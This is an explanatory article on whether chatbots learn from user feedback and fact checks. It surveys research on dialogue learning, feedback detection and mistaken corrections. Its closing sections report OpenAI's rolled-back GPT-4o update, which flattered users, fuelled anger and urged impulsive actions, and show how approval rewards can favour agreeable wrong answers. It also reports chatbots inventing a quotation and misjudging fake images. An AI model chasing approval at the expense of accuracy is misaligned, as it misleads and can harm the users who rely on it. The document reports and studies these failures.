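|---|---|---|
| Fake picture of a broken Ryanair window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected itself, but both Gemini models did not |
| Video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | No change |
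| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok did not change |

Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. The sixth was a new error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Grok had invented a quotation from him, and after the fact check it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

Most of the corrections therefore seem to have reached the chatbots. But Full Fact had no comparison group of claims without a fact check, and its daily test showed that chatbots' answers can change anyway. The best evidence comes from answers that cited the fact checks, such as those from Grok and one Gemini model about a fake image of burning ambulances. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it covers only the questions that produced errors.

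OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably online. The result is consistent with corrections reaching the system, but it is little evidence of what Gemini would have answered before the corrections were published.

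Chatbots did better in the NPR test that Huo described. One story in that test falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard supplied fact checks for the test's stories, so written corrections may already have been available. Many of Full Fact's claims were also about pictures and videos, which are probably harder to match with a written correction.

Finding the right evidence may be the hardest step. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, but evidence selected for them could help.

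### Asking users what went wrong

Training a system on feedback can change its answers for every user. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that collected its own training examples while making small talk with paid online workers. It estimated from each worker's messages whether the worker was satisfied. If so, it saved the worker's latest message as an example of good conversation. If not, it replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the worker's answer as feedback. The researchers then trained the chatbot to predict both kinds of message.

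The researchers measured how often the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 options. When it started with 20,000 examples of conversation between people, adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 pieces of feedback raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Feedback was more valuable, since 20,000 pieces helped about as much as 60,000 saved messages. Training the chatbot to imitate its own replies lowered its accuracy, even when the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to satisfy the worker.

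The chatbot's own confidence was a poor guide to when it should ask for feedback. Here, a low-confidence rule is compared with a small classifier trained on 1,000 examples of workers' reactions:

| Method | Share of poor replies it caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, best overall setting | 99% | 39% |
| Low confidence, stricter setting | 4% | 50% |
| Classifier of user satisfaction | 84% | 84% |

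The classifier had an advantage because it could use the worker's reaction to the reply. Small talk also allows many good replies, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean a mistake. With factual questions, the classifier would miss any error that the user doesn't notice.

### Learning from ratings over several rounds

Feedback has improved factual systems too. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022), researchers trained a program on user feedback to re-rank the answers of a retrieval system already in use. Accuracy rose by 1.84 points over the original system, and it also rose on a Canadian set of questions for which they had collected no feedback.

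In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a system on feedback from its users. Online workers asked questions about Wikipedia passages. The system either picked out a phrase as the answer or indicated that the passage did not contain one, and the worker marked the response as correct, partially correct or wrong. Over nine rounds, the researchers updated the model after every 200 responses and put it back into use.

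The marks show how good a response was, but not what a better one would have been. Learning from such limited feedback is called bandit learning. Each update moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\alpha_1 r_1 \nabla \log \pi(\hat{u}) + \alpha_2 r_2 \nabla \log \pi(\hat{y}) + \beta \nabla H$$

Here $\pi(\hat{u})$ is the probability the model gave to its decision about whether the passage contained an answer, and $\pi(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the phrase it chose. The user's mark determines the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a higher reward makes the same choice more likely in future. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ adjust for changes in the model since it gave the response. *H* is the entropy of the answerability decision, and including it discourages the model from becoming too certain too soon.

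Results on separate test questions improved over the rounds. A model first trained on questions about news articles also adapted to the workers' Wikipedia questions. Gao and colleagues report that performance was worse without the separate decision about answerability, so learning when to abstain helped. But the workers were paid to give feedback as part of the task, and a phrase from a known passage is easier to check than an answer from a model's memory.

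### Feedback in ordinary chats

Users who don't rate an answer may still reveal a problem with it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for signs of this in two collections of real chats. WildChat came from a free chatbot service, and LMSYS from a site where people compare models. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, with or without correcting it, or asked for missing information.

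Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from the same collection and found that about 82% of follow-up messages gave no explicit feedback, while 17% contained negative feedback. Liu and colleagues used a broader definition of feedback, and their sample consisted mostly of long conversations. Neither figure measures how often users correct a factual error.

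Programs that search conversations for feedback can miss much of it. In the harder of two tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints, sometimes given the complaint and sometimes not. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 of these answers at a time. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table shows scores after training on WildChat data. Higher scores are better.

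| Training data | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Vicuna: WildBench | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, while complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes. Much of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since random questions worked nearly as well or better. Both tests grade general quality, so they are weak evidence about factual accuracy.

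Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that automatic graders hide the value of feedback. They planted errors, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition, in answers to 500 difficult requests, then asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. They repeated the test with 1,000 examples from real chats. The table shows how often the new answer resolved the problem.

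| Model | Planted errors: no feedback → feedback | Real chats: no feedback → feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% → 96% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 78% | 26% → 53% |

In the real chats where only the answer written with feedback resolved the problem, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that feedback was useless.

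The planted errors give the more reliable result because the feedback on them was written to match a known mistake. In the real chats, an answer counted as a success if it addressed the user's complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. Human and automatic marks also agreed poorly on the real chats, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves the answer it refers to, but they did not train a model on the improved answers to see whether its later answers got better.

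Their data also show why developers can't apply every correction to everyone. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real chats as applying to all users who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than correcting an error.

### Mistaken corrections

Even a sincere factual correction may be wrong, and this becomes more of a problem as systems improve. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that users object to 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows the objections a developer would collect from 2,000 answers.

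| System's accuracy | Objections to right answers | Objections to wrong answers | Share of objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 95% | 95 | 30 | 76% |

If users' habits stay the same, most objections to an accurate system are mistaken. Combining feedback from several people helps because, at 90% accuracy, the chance of a mistaken objection falls from 60% when one user objects to 20% when two users independently object to the same answer. But users who share a misconception do not make independent mistakes, so a developer would still need to check their corrections against a reliable source.

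### Approval and the GPT-4o update

Users can also approve of a bad answer. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, and *WildReward* found that some users criticised correct refusals. Training on approval could therefore teach a model to please users even when that makes it less accurate.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, partly for this reason. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

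The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable responses. It believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user holds a false belief. A right answer gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time, while a wrong answer that agrees with the user gets one 80% of the time. The main reward averages 1 for the right answer and 0.7 for the wrong one, because it misses many errors. If each thumbs-up adds *k* points, the average rewards are

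$$\text{right answer: } 1 + 0.4k, \qquad \text{agreeable wrong answer: } 0.7 + 0.8k$$

The wrong answer earns more once *k* is above 0.75. If the main reward gave every wrong answer 0, that threshold would be 2.5. How much approval data a developer can safely use therefore depends on how well the other rewards detect mistakes. A calibration reward that used thumbs-up ratings instead of right-or-wrong marks would have a similar flaw, because the model would learn to predict approval instead of accuracy.

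OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update, and none of them tested for sycophancy. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which could not expose a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

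This is the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed. It also does not measure any loss of factual accuracy. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could help if users later discover that an answer was wrong, but it would not catch errors they never notice.
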